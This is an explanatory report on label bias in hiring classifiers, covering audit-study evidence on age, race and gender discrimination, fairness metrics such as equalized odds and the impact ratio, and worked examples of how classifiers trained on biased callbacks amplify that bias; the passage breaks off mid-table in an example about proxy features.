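# Label bias in hiring decisions and the limits of fairness tests on convenience samples

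## Recorded decisions, deserved decisions and how fairness is scored

A hiring classifier is a program that sorts job applicants into those an employer should pursue and those it should turn away. Developers usually build one by training a machine-learning algorithm on records of past applicants and recruiters' decisions about them. The algorithm works out a rule that reproduces those decisions as closely as it can. A developer, employer or outside auditor may then check whether the rule treats men and women, or younger and older people, alike. Many such checks compare the classifier's choices with the recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters discriminated, their decisions differ systematically from those a fair process would have produced. Researchers call this difference label bias, and it affects both the classifier and the check.

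Employers adopt these tools largely because of the volume of applications. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates and cites a count of over 250 artificial intelligence tools for human resources. The legal stakes are also high. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal laws extend similar protection to older people and people with disabilities. Such traits are called protected characteristics.

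### From advertisement to label

*Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) describes hiring as a funnel of small decisions, and an applicant can drop out at any of them. To fill an administrative assistant job, for example, an employer writes a job description and pays to advertise it online. The advertising platform chooses which eligible users see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will click on it. If someone sees it and applies, a recruiter or a program screens the application and either rejects it or passes it on. If it passes, the employer gets in touch, usually to offer an interview. This positive response is called a callback. After the interviews, the employer selects someone and settles the pay.

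The employer's database records each step. Fabris and colleagues list the outcomes it can record for a candidate: applied, screened in, interviewed, hired, retained, promoted. A developer has to pick one of these as the label, which is what the classifier learns to predict, and there is no settled practice for choosing. Only three of the 20 datasets in their survey use an employer's decision about an applicant as the label. One covers roughly 900,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and records whether each candidate received a callback. Another records job offers, and the third records whether a candidate was recruited or shortlisted. Labels in the other datasets include Walmart employees' performance ratings and online workers' judgments of whether speakers in YouTube clips deserved an interview.

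Research on discrimination usually uses the callback as its label. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Fairness* that nearly all audit studies, which are field experiments that send fictitious applications to real employers, stop at that stage. An advantage of the callback is that it is recorded for every applicant, whereas a performance rating exists only for people who were hired. Statisticians speak of selective labels when an earlier decision-maker determines who has an outcome. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) gives the example of a manager who demands a higher predicted productivity from African American applicants than from white ones. The more biased the manager is, the fewer African Americans enter the training data. Callback data avoid this problem, but they record only the recruiter's opinion.

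### Training on one part and testing on the rest

X is what the application contains, such as education, work history and skills, and A is the applicant's group. Y is the label, with Y = 1 for a callback and Y = 0 for none. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the classifier's decision, with Ŷ = 1 if it selects the applicant. Most classifiers compute a score for each applicant, and the developer then sets a cut-off. Sariola and colleagues, for instance, had their classifiers select the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, because employers in their data had called back 16%.

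Testing a classifier on the same applicants it learned from would overstate its performance, because an algorithm can partly memorise its examples. Developers therefore usually split the records at random before training. The algorithm learns from one part, the training set, and the developer holds back the other, the test set, to measure how well the classifier works on applicants who were not in the training set. Sariola and colleagues used a common split of 80% for training and 20% for testing.

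Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets guards only against memorising. If recruiters passed over good applicants from one group, they did so at about the same rate in both sets. If some people never saw the advertisement, they are missing from both. The test set can therefore show whether the classifier's predictions match these recruiters' decisions about new applicants, but it provides no independent evidence of whether the recruiters were right. This is why Sariola and colleagues object to the habit of evaluating on "the very same flawed data".

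### Two labels for each applicant

To say that a recruiter's decision was wrong, we need a second label to compare it with. The recorded label, Y, is the human decision stored in the data. The deserved label, Y*, is the decision the same applicant would have received from a process free of discrimination. Nobody observes Y* directly. An employer who turned down a 60-year-old has a record of the refusal, but not of what the decision would have been if age had played no part.

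*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same idea with two worlds. In a "fair world" that we cannot observe, every applicant has the label they ought to have. A biasing process distorts that world, and the dataset comes from the distorted version. On this view, a good classifier is one that would be accurate in the fair world, and accuracy on the available records matters only to the extent that the two worlds agree.

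A "deserved" decision here is the one a process free of discrimination would make about the application. It does not predict how well the person would do the job. People can disagree about what such a process would decide, and Favier and colleagues work with two possible assumptions. Under the first, which they call "We're All Equal", two candidates with the same relevant record have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Under the second, statistical parity, the groups have equal base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group that has the positive label. The assumptions can conflict. Suppose a delivery firm needs licensed drivers and fewer members of one group hold a licence. Only the first assumption then allows that group a lower deserved base rate. Callback records cannot settle which assumption is right, however many there are, because they contain only Y.

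### The confusion matrix and the rates built on it

Fairness checks begin with a count. For each group, the tester sorts the applicants by label and by the classifier's verdict, which gives four cells. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. Here it is for an invented group of 100 applicants, 30 of whom have a positive label:

| | Classifier selects (Ŷ = 1) | Classifier rejects (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
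|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label (Y = 1) | 24 true positives | 6 false negatives | 30 |
| Negative label (Y = 0) | 14 false positives | 56 true negatives | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The words "true" and "false" mean only that the classifier's decision matches or differs from the label. A false positive is someone with a negative label whom the classifier selects.

Three rates follow from the table:

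- The **selection rate** is the share of the whole group that the classifier selects, here 38 of 100, or 38%.
- The **true positive rate** is the share of people with a positive label whom it selects: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of people with a negative label whom it selects: 14 of 70, or 20%.

A tester can compute the selection rate from the bottom row of the table alone, without any labels, for a tool's choices or a recruiter's. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group gives the impact ratio, which New York City requires in audits of automated hiring tools. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups were selected at the same rate. In a worked example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black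 applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

Demographic parity requires the proportion of people selected within each group a, written P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections. First, an employer could meet this standard by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, where the true outcome is more common in one group, demographic parity rules out even a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly.

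They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Among people with the same label, the chance of selection then doesn't depend on group membership. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

The two standards can give opposite verdicts on one classifier. Add to the invented group a second one, also of 100 applicants, of whom only 10 have a positive label. Let the classifier work at the same rates as before. It selects 80% of the 10 and 20% of the other 90, which makes 8 + 18 = 26 people. Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, because the selection rates are 38% and 26%, and the impact ratio is 0.68. The general relation, with b for a group's base rate, is

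selection rate = b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

When two groups differ in their base rate b, a classifier can meet both standards only if its true and false positive rates are equal, that is, if it selects people without regard to their label. The choice between the standards therefore depends on why the base rates differ. If the difference reflects who deserves a callback, the case for equalized odds is stronger. If recruiters produced the difference by discriminating, it does not justify selecting the groups at different rates.

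Hardt and colleagues took Y to be the "true outcome", and their main example was credit, where the label is whether a borrower defaulted. A default is an event, whatever the lender thought of the borrower, whereas a missing callback is a recruiter's judgement. Later uses of the metric have nonetheless kept the assumption. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness testing at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) observe that papers on such metrics commonly admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Fabris and colleagues also urge caution about treating hiring labels as ground truth, especially in measures that depend on them.

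### Three ways for the data to mislead

Label bias is a systematic difference between recorded and deserved labels that depends on group membership. The data include the right people, but some of their labels are wrong, and the errors affect one group more.

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the people in the data and the people the conclusion is about. It can make the result wrong even if every label is correct. For example, an employer's advertisement might reach few older workers, and the employer might then draw conclusions about older workers in general.

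Sampling noise is the chance variation in an estimate that comes from which people happen to be in the sample. It shrinks as a random sample grows.

That last definition assumes a random sample, meaning people drawn from a known population by a known random procedure. Hiring data are rarely collected this way. A convenience sample is data used because they were available, such as one employer's past applications or the records a software vendor has gathered from its clients. Even a file of a million applications is a convenience sample if it holds whoever happened to apply. Such a sample may be fairly representative, but nobody knows the chance that a given person had of entering it, so nobody can tell from the data alone how far it differs from the population of interest. Sariola and colleagues use the term for data from real hiring processes, and they expect such data to have both selection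 bias and label bias.

### A pool of 2,000 applicants

The worked examples in later sections use one invented pool of applicants, with the deserved labels set by assumption. The pool has two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 deserve a callback and 700 do not. Recruiters call all 300 deserving applicants in group A and 200 of the 300 in group B. They call nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
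|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserve a callback and receive one (Y* = 1, Y = 1) | 300 | 200 |
| Deserve a callback and receive none (Y* = 1, Y = 0) | 0 | 100 |
| Do not deserve a callback and receive none (Y* = 0, Y = 0) | 700 | 700 |

An employer's database would show only the recorded labels. In group B, the 100 deserving applicants whom recruiters passed over would have the same label as the 700 others without a callback.

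The pool isolates label bias. It contains the whole population of interest, all 2,000 people, so there is no selection bias or sampling noise. Its errors also run in only one direction, as in a model from *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), which uses a biased hiring manager's résumé scores as one of its motivating examples. In that model, each positive label in the disadvantaged group turns negative with a fixed probability, which here would be one third. In Favier and colleagues' model, recruiters can also give undeserved callbacks to a favoured group. Both models simplify by making the chance of an error depend only on a person's group and deserved label, not the rest of the résumé. A real recruiter might pass over some members of group B far more readily than others. The equal numbers of deserving applicants are also an assumption, which would need evidence in a real pool.

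## What field experiments show about bias in hiring decisions

In the invented pool, both groups had 300 deserving applicants by assumption. Researchers who run audit studies can make two groups equally qualified in practice because they write the applications themselves.

### How an audit study works

Researchers begin with fictitious résumés that are plausible for the job they want to study. They assign the protected characteristic at random, through a detail an employer is likely to notice. A name can signal race or sex, a graduation date can signal age, and membership of a gay organisation can signal sexual orientation. They then apply to real vacancies, usually sending several applications to each, and record which applications receive a callback.

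In some earlier studies, trained actors applied for jobs in person, but an actor who expects discrimination may behave in a way that produces it. Neumark (2012) reports in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the Urban Institute's testers heard about the "pervasive problem of discrimination" during their training. Most researchers now send written applications, which remove this influence.

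Random assignment matters because real applicants differ in many ways at once. In an employer's records, older applicants may have more experience than younger ones, and the two groups may also differ in schooling and in ways the records do not show. Any of these differences could explain a gap in callbacks. If chance alone decides which age or name goes on a résumé, the rest of the résumé is the same on average in both groups.

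Let Y(1) be the response that an application would get with a distinctively Black name, and Y(0) the response that the same application would get with a distinctively white one. The employer sees only one version, so nobody observes both responses. But the applications with Black names are a random part of the whole set, and their callback rate therefore estimates the average of Y(1) over all the applications. The rest estimate the average of Y(0) in the same way. Apart from sampling noise,

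callback rate with Black names − callback rate with white names = average of Y(1) − Y(0).

The right-hand side is the average effect of the name on the employer's decision.

The two assumptions about deserved labels that Favier and colleagues described disagree only when the groups differ in relevant qualifications. In this design the groups have the same relevant qualifications, so both assumptions give them the same deserved base rate. A lasting gap in recorded callbacks is therefore evidence of label bias.

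Employers may read more into a signal than the researchers intended. In *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) pooled correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and concluded that the penalty for sexual orientation seemed to come mainly from the suggestion of activism and less from the orientation itself.

### Forty thousand applications in three age bands

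This report's largest source of evidence on age is an experiment by Neumark, Burn and Button (2019). According to Sariola and colleagues, the three economists sent 40,208 applications to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administrative assistance, janitorial work and security. The fictitious applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51, or 64 to 66.

Applications to the same opening showed comparable skill, but across the experiment the researchers varied other details, including college attendance, volunteering, Spanish ability, typing speed and employee-of-the-month awards. Some applications contained two typing errors. This variation let the researchers see how much employers cared about qualifications as well as age.

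Age is harder to randomise than a name, because a realistic résumé for a 65-year-old shows a longer work history than one for a 30-year-old. If researchers give both applicants the same few years of experience, employers may wonder what the older one did for the other three decades, but with a full career for the older applicant, the résumés differ in more than age. Neumark, Burn and Button used several kinds of work history for older applicants, including some with a late move into a less demanding job.

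In relative terms, callbacks were about 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and about 35% lower for the oldest. In the data that Sariola and colleagues analysed, employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants, so the rates for the other two groups were roughly 15% and 12%. Older women fared worse than older men, and in retail sales the age penalty for women was twice as large.

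The experiment covered entry-level jobs in only four occupations, but for those jobs it allows a kind of comparison that an employer's files do not. Sariola and colleagues later used the same data to test classifiers.

### Differences between employers

An average can hide large differences between employers. To measure these differences, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They applied to up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to every job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. The researchers also randomised signals of sex, age, sexual orientation, gender identity and political leaning.

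Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the average contact rate for Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points after adjusting for sampling noise.

The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues estimated that a few companies discriminated severely and most did so mildly, and they could not rule out that all 108 favoured white names at least slightly.

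Identifying those few is a separate statistical problem, because some companies will show a large gap by chance. Kline and colleagues used a rule meant to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the companies they named, on average. They named 23 companies, so about 22 of them should have a racial gap. These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts.

Men and women had about the same average chance of contact, but the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the differences roughly cancelled out. Clothing shops tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men. If a software vendor pooled the records of such companies, the data might contain labels biased in both directions but show no overall gender gap.

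The age penalty in this experiment was small, at 0.6 points for applicants whose graduation date implied an age over 40. Neumark, Burn and Button found a much larger penalty, which may be partly because their oldest applicants were close to retirement and partly because they studied different employers. Kline and colleagues also found a proportionally smaller racial gap than most earlier work. They suggest this may be because very large companies are less biased and because their applicants had a high contact rate to begin with. They found no significant penalty for belonging to an LGBTQ club or listing gender-neutral pronouns, although these estimates were less precise.

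Industry explained about half of the variation between companies in both the racial and gender gaps, while location explained little. Gaps also varied little between the outside firms that run companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, but this is only a correlation because the study did not randomize recruiting practices.

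Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, objected that audits measure discrimination by the average firm, while the level of discrimination in the market depends on the marginal firm. If few employers discriminate, applicants can perhaps avoid them and find work elsewhere with little difficulty. This matters for wages, but it does little to help someone training a classifier, because the labels come from particular employers. Labels from one of the most discriminatory employers will be much more biased than the market average suggests.

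### Results across jobs, groups and countries

Most audit studies of race and ethnicity have found a penalty for minorities, though its size varies greatly. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), re-analysed the data from six hiring experiments. These are some of their estimates before any correction:

| Country and dates | Group with the lower callback rate | Comparison group's callback rate | Gap, in percentage points |
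|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2005–06 | Middle Eastern applicants | 26.9% | 9.5 |
| Belgium, 2011–12 | Turkish applicants | 32.9% | 8.2 |
| Canada, 2008 | Pakistani applicants | 14.2% | 7.3 |
| Canada, 2008 | British applicants | 14.2% | 3.1 |
| Malaysia, 2011 | Malay applicants, compared with Chinese | 22.2% | 15.2 |
| Cyprus, 2010–11 | Gay men | 55.4% | 41.0 |
| United States, 2001–02 | Applicants with Black-sounding names | 9.7% | 3.0 |

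The American gap is almost a third of the white callback rate, though it looks small in percentage points. In Malaysia the penalty fell on the country's majority. Neumark and Rich concluded that the surprising Canadian penalty for British applicants was probably spurious, for a reason explained below.

Lippens and colleagues found that employers discriminated against older applicants more strongly in Europe than in the United States. Ethnic discrimination had fallen significantly in Europe over the period they covered, but they saw no clear recent change for the other characteristics.

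Gender results are much more mixed. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 American audit studies conducted between 1990 and 2022, covering 243,202 applications, and found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023), a wider international analysis of 57 studies, found that being a woman raised the chance of a callback by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.4. Results from single studies varied much more. One estimated an advantage for women of 9.9 points, and another a disadvantage of 6.3, though the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

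Both pairs of researchers trace much of this disagreement to the kind of job. Employers tend to favour men in male-dominated occupations and women in female-dominated ones. An overall average therefore depends on which occupations the researchers studied. If they had sent more applications for construction jobs and fewer for nursing jobs, the average would probably have moved towards men, even if every employer had behaved the same way.

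The pattern also varies by race. Park and Oh found that in jobs held mostly by women, white women received more callbacks than white men, but Black women did not receive more than Black men. A correction that treated all women alike would miss this difference.

The direction of bias may also shift over time. PsyPost's *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time* reports on a meta-analysis by Schaerer and colleagues (2023) of field audits from 1976 to 2020, covering 361,645 applications. Bias against women had declined, while bias against men had stayed about the same. An employer who trains a classifier on decades of old applications may therefore teach it a bias that has since weakened or disappeared among recruiters.

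### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even a perfectly run audit study can falsely detect discrimination or miss it, because employers cannot see everything about an applicant on a résumé.

Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose expected productivity is above some bar. Productivity depends partly on visible qualifications and partly on unseen qualities, such as reliability. The employer holds groups A and B to the same bar and believes that their unseen qualities are the same on average but vary more within group A.

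Suppose the researchers send only modest résumés. An applicant with a modest résumé gets over the bar only if their unseen ability is exceptionally high, which is more common in group A because its members vary more. Group A therefore gets more callbacks, although the employer has no prejudice against group B. With outstanding résumés, group B gets more callbacks, because only exceptionally low unseen ability would keep an applicant below the bar, and that is also more common in group A.

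Neumark writes this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation,

probability of a callback = Φ((q + γ − c) / σ).

Here q is the value of the visible qualifications, c is the bar, and σ is the standard deviation of unseen ability. The term γ is the discriminatory penalty, which is zero for group A and negative for group B if employers discriminate against it. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the bar into a probability.

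Suppose a résumé is one unit below the bar, so q − c = −1. If σ is 1 for group A and 0.8 for group B, and neither group faces a penalty, group A's callback rate is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and group B's is Φ(−1.25), or 10.6%. An audit study would report a gap of 5.3 points. If the résumé were one unit above the bar instead, the rates would be 84.1% and 89.4%, and the study would seem to show discrimination against group A.

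If all the résumés are of the same quality, researchers can't tell a penalty against a group from a difference in how much unseen ability varies within each group. Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality and measure how strongly callbacks respond in each group. Visible qualifications make less difference to callbacks when unseen ability varies more, so researchers can infer the relative variation by comparing the groups' responses.

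The next table adds to the example a stronger résumé that is half a unit below the bar. Group B appears twice, once for each of two possible results for the stronger résumé. The figures in brackets are the distances from the bar that correspond to each rate, in that group's own standard deviations.

| | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15.9% (−1.00) | 30.9% (−0.50) |
| Group B, first possibility | 10.6% (−1.25) | 26.6% (−0.625) |
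| Group B, second possibility | 10.6% (−1.25) | 22.7% (−0.75) |

The better résumé moves group A by 0.5 standard deviations and, under the first possibility, moves group B by 0.625. If the improvement is worth the same in both groups, group B's spread is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 times group A's. Multiplying group B's −1.25 by 0.8 puts its weaker résumé at −1.00 on group A's scale, the same as group A's weaker résumé. The penalty is therefore zero, and the whole gap comes from the difference in spread.

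Under the second possibility, the better résumé moves group B by 0.5, the same as group A. The spreads are therefore equal and no rescaling is needed, so group B's weaker résumé stays at −1.25, a penalty of −0.25. The callback rates for the weaker résumé are the same under both possibilities, but only the second involves discrimination.

The calculation depends on the normal distribution, on employers using a bar of this kind, and above all on a qualification being worth the same in both groups. The last assumption could easily fail. An employer might discount a degree when a Black applicant holds it, and that discrimination would then appear in the corrected estimate as a wider spread of unseen ability. Researchers who vary several qualifications can check whether all of them imply the same ratio of spreads, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

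Neumark applied the method to an American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which employers received résumés of lower and higher quality. Better résumés raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to 10.8%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%. The two-résumé calculation above would put the spread for Black applicants at about 3.4 times that for white applicants. If the 6.7% had been 8.0%, the ratio would have been about 1. The rise for Black names was not statistically significant, so a ratio based on it alone is weak evidence. Neumark instead fitted one model to all the applications, using many qualifications at once.

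The weak response for Black names suggests, if anything, a wider spread for Black applicants. When callback rates are well below half, as they were here, a wider spread helps a group in this model, so the raw racial gap would understate discrimination.

Other experiments gave less clear results. Neumark and Rich found more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in jobs and housing since 2000, but only ten had the data the correction needs. In the four housing studies, the evidence of discrimination held up. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This is a serious reason not to take every published gap at face value, but the correction also makes estimates less precise, so an estimate can lose significance even when the true gap is not zero. Neumark and Rich also note that the large age experiment gave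 ambiguous results for men but not for women.

Researchers also disagree about whether to remove this part of the gap. Neumark and Rich argue that, as far as they know, the legal literature has not counted treating groups differently because of their spread as discrimination. They also regard this part of the gap as a by-product of the experiment, because real applicants do not all have résumés of one standard quality. Kline and colleagues take the broader view that an employer whose decision depends on perceived race or sex has treated people unequally, whatever the motive.

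The broader view seems closer to the definition of label bias, since two identical applications received different labels because of the name. But the experiments use standard résumés, and the part of a gap that comes from spread could shrink, grow or reverse among real applicants, so simply subtracting an experimental gap from an employer's records would not reliably correct them.

### From an average gap to individual labels

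Even a precise and correctly interpreted gap is an average, but a classifier learns from individual labels. In the version of the age data that Sariola and colleagues used, which combines the two older bands, employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones. At the younger group's rate, the older applicants would have had about 1,190 more callbacks. The average doesn't identify which of the nearly 22,000 refusals of older applicants make up that shortfall, and most of those applicants would have been refused at any age.

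The experiment does not determine how many labels are biased. Employers may have judged the older applicants correctly and been too generous to the younger ones, in which case about 620 younger applicants received callbacks they did not deserve. Random assignment shows that the two groups deserved the same callback rate, but not what that rate is. Some employers may also have preferred older applicants, which would offset the opposite preference in the average. The true number of biased labels could then be higher than either figure.

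Sending several applications to the same job gives only a little more evidence about whether that employer discriminates. With eight applications per job, an employer who contacts three white applicants and one Black applicant may be discriminating, or may have chosen them for other reasons that happened to favor the white applicants. Kline and colleagues estimated that at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment discriminated against Black names, as did at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies they singled out.

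Kline and colleagues also cite research in which unequal treatment at the callback stage predicted later hiring decisions, so the gap probably doesn't disappear at the interview. Because the applicants in an audit study are fictitious, they are never interviewed or hired. The study can show that employers passed over older applicants with comparable résumés, but it can't measure who would have done the job well.

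## How a classifier learns the bias in its labels

A callback records what a recruiter thought of an application. A developer who wants to predict good work instead may look for a later label, such as an interview score, a performance review or a promotion. But the person giving the rating may be biased and score equally good candidates differently. Or the label may measure something other than the quality the employer is looking for, which can put a group at a disadvantage even if every entry is accurate.

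Favier and colleagues give the example of a widely used American health care algorithm that relied on patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker, on average, than white patients with the same risk score. This can happen even when costs are recorded accurately, because they measure spending rather than illness.

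### What each label records

All the common hiring labels involve somebody's judgement, and the later ones exist for fewer people.

| Label | What it records | Who has one |
|---|---|---|
| Callback | A recruiter's opinion of the application | Every applicant |
| Interview score | A grader's opinion of the answers, and perhaps of voice and appearance | Interviewed candidates |
| Performance review | A manager's opinion of past work | Employees |
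| Promotion | A manager's forecast of future work, if there is a vacancy | Employees who stay long enough |

Interview scores depend on who does the grading. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments done with Aspiring Minds, a testing firm whose software learns from human ratings to score video interviews. Graders in the United States and India saw a randomly chosen text, audio or video version of the same interviews. They also answered questionnaires about traits such as how much they trust their feelings and respect authority. The researchers found that graders can differ systematically, and that measuring these differences before training lets a developer allow for some of them. An employer who buys the software probably can't do the same, because it probably knows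 nothing about the graders.

Differences between graders bias the labels if a grader's strictness depends on the candidate's group, or if one group's interviews happen to go to the stricter graders. A grader who is equally strict with everyone lowers all the scores they give by the same amount, which does not bias the labels by itself.

Performance reviews and promotions seem closer to what an employer wants to know. In *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue (2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Each year, supervisors rated every employee low, medium or high on performance over the past year and, separately, on "potential", meaning what the person could contribute in future.

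Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance and 21% less likely to get the lowest, but they were 28% less likely to get the top rating for potential. A classifier trained on the performance ratings would tend to favour women, and one trained on the potential ratings would tend to favour men, even though the same supervisors gave both ratings to the same people at the same time.

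Potential ratings are forecasts, so Benson and colleagues could check them against later outcomes. Among employees with the same performance and potential ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men a year later, whether or not they had been promoted. Women were also less likely to leave the company. Supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings again the following year.

This check has a weakness because the later performance ratings also came from managers, who might have been too generous to women. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely. The company did not show employees their ratings, so a manager could not use a generous one to raise morale. A high performance rating also improved a woman's chance of promotion about as much as a man's. In a separate group of sales workers, women sold about 6% more than men. This evidence does not rule out generous ratings among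 the managers themselves, but it makes generosity a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

The potential ratings seem to have suffered from both biased raters and a poorly chosen quantity. *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025), a later summary of the study, names stereotyping and "strategic retention" as the two mechanisms. Stereotyping is a bias in the rater. Strategic retention means that supervisors gave higher ratings to people they were afraid of losing, so the ratings partly measured how much a supervisor wanted to keep someone. Men whose colleagues were promoted ahead of them were 32% more likely than usual to leave, while women in the same position were 12% more likely. Employees the company considered likely to leave received higher potential ratings the next year, although they did not go on to perform better.

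Women were 13% less likely than men to be promoted in a given year, and their lower potential ratings accounted for about half of that gap. Yet the ratings predicted future performance even after Benson and colleagues controlled for current performance. The researchers estimated that ignoring both potential and gender would nearly close the promotion gap but lower the average performance of the people promoted. A developer who discards a biased label may therefore also lose useful information.

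### The relation between deserved and recorded chances

If a developer chooses callbacks as the label, an algorithm trained on them estimates the chance of a recorded callback for each kind of applicant. Favier and colleagues worked out how this differs from the chance that such an applicant deserves a callback.

Take applicants from group a with the same résumé x, and let p be the share who deserve a callback. There are two ways to end up with a recorded callback. An applicant can deserve one and get it, or can get one without deserving it. Let s be the survival rate, the share of deserved callbacks that recruiters actually give, and let u be the upgrade rate, the share of undeserving applicants who get a callback anyway. Adding the two routes together gives the recorded chance r:

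r = s × p + u × (1 − p).

In the notation used earlier, p is P(Y* = 1 | x, a) and r is P(Y = 1 | x, a). The rates s and u can differ between groups but, by assumption, not between résumés within a group. Then r = u + (s − u) × p, which is a straight line in p. If recruiters make no errors, s is 1 and u is 0, so r equals p. If they miss a third of the deserving applicants in a group and upgrade nobody, s is 2/3 and u is 0, so r is two thirds of p for every applicant in that group.

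Favier and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented dataset. Three quarters of the men with a master's degree have a positive label, compared with half of the women. For doctorates, the shares are all of the men and two thirds of the women, and nobody with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label. At each level of education, the women's share is two thirds of the men's. Favier and colleagues prove that if equally qualified men and women deserve the same chance of a positive label, this kind of label bias always produces a straight-line relation between the two groups' recorded chances. Records without such a relation therefore can't have been produced this way, but finding one doesn't prove that they were, since something else could have produced the same pattern.

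### What happens at a cut-off of one half

A classifier has to turn these chances into decisions, and this step can make a moderate bias much worse. Recruiters in the invented pool of 2,000 missed a third of the deserving applicants in group B. Suppose that the applicants have three kinds of résumé, in the same numbers in both groups:

| Résumé | Applicants in each group | Deserving applicants in each group | Callbacks in group A | Callbacks in group B |
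|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Middling | 300 | 210 (70%) | 210 (70%) | 140 (47%) |
| Weak | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before.

The classifier uses the résumé and the group, and selects anyone whose recorded chance of a callback is above one half. It selects all 400 people in group A with a strong or middling résumé. In group B it selects only the 100 with strong résumés, because middling applicants there have a recorded chance of 47%. It rejects all 300 of those middling applicants, although 210 deserved a callback and 140 had received one.

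The classifier disadvantages group B much more than the recruiters it learned from did. Their impact ratio for group B was 200 / 300, or 0.67, and the classifier's is 100 / 400, or 0.25. The recruiters called some middling applicants in group B and passed over others. The classifier makes the same decision for everyone with the same résumé and group, so a callback rate slightly below one half for these applicants becomes a selection rate of zero.

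With no upgrades, the recorded chance is above one half only if p is greater than 0.5 / s. An applicant in group B therefore needs more than a 75% chance of deserving a callback to be selected, while an applicant in group A needs more than 50%. If recruiters missed half of group B's deserving applicants, the classifier would select nobody from the group, however good the résumé. Undeserved callbacks lower the threshold. If recruiters also upgraded 10% of the undeserving applicants in group A, an applicant there with a 45% chance of deserving a callback would have a recorded chance of 50.5%, which is enough to be selected.

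A cut-off can also hide bias. If the recruiters had missed a quarter of group B's deserving applicants instead of a third, the recorded chance for middling résumés would have been 52.5%, and the classifier would have selected the same number of people from both groups.

Callback rates are usually well below one half, so developers often select a fixed share of applicants with the highest scores, as Sariola and colleagues did. This can lead to the same result. If the employer in the example has room for 500 people, ranking applicants by score again selects the same 400 from group A and 100 from group B. If there is room for 800, all the strong and middling applicants from both groups are selected, and the bias has no effect on who is chosen.

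In this model, the order of applicants within each group stays the same as long as s is greater than u, but the bias distorts comparisons between groups. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the scores would amount to using a different cut-off for each group, but the records alone do not generally determine which cut-offs would be right.

### Why deleting the protected characteristic often fails

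An obvious response is to stop the classifier from using the group. This would work perfectly in the example. Across both groups, 350 of the 600 middling applicants (58%) received a callback, so a classifier that cannot tell the groups apart would select all 600, along with everyone who has a strong résumé.

It works because nothing else on these résumés differs between the groups. Suppose instead that the résumés mention hobbies, and that 90% of group B and 10% of group A list a hobby that has nothing to do with the job. The middling applicants then divide like this:

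| Middling résumés | Group A | Group B | Callbacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the hobby | 30 | 270 | 147 of 300 (49%) | Reject |
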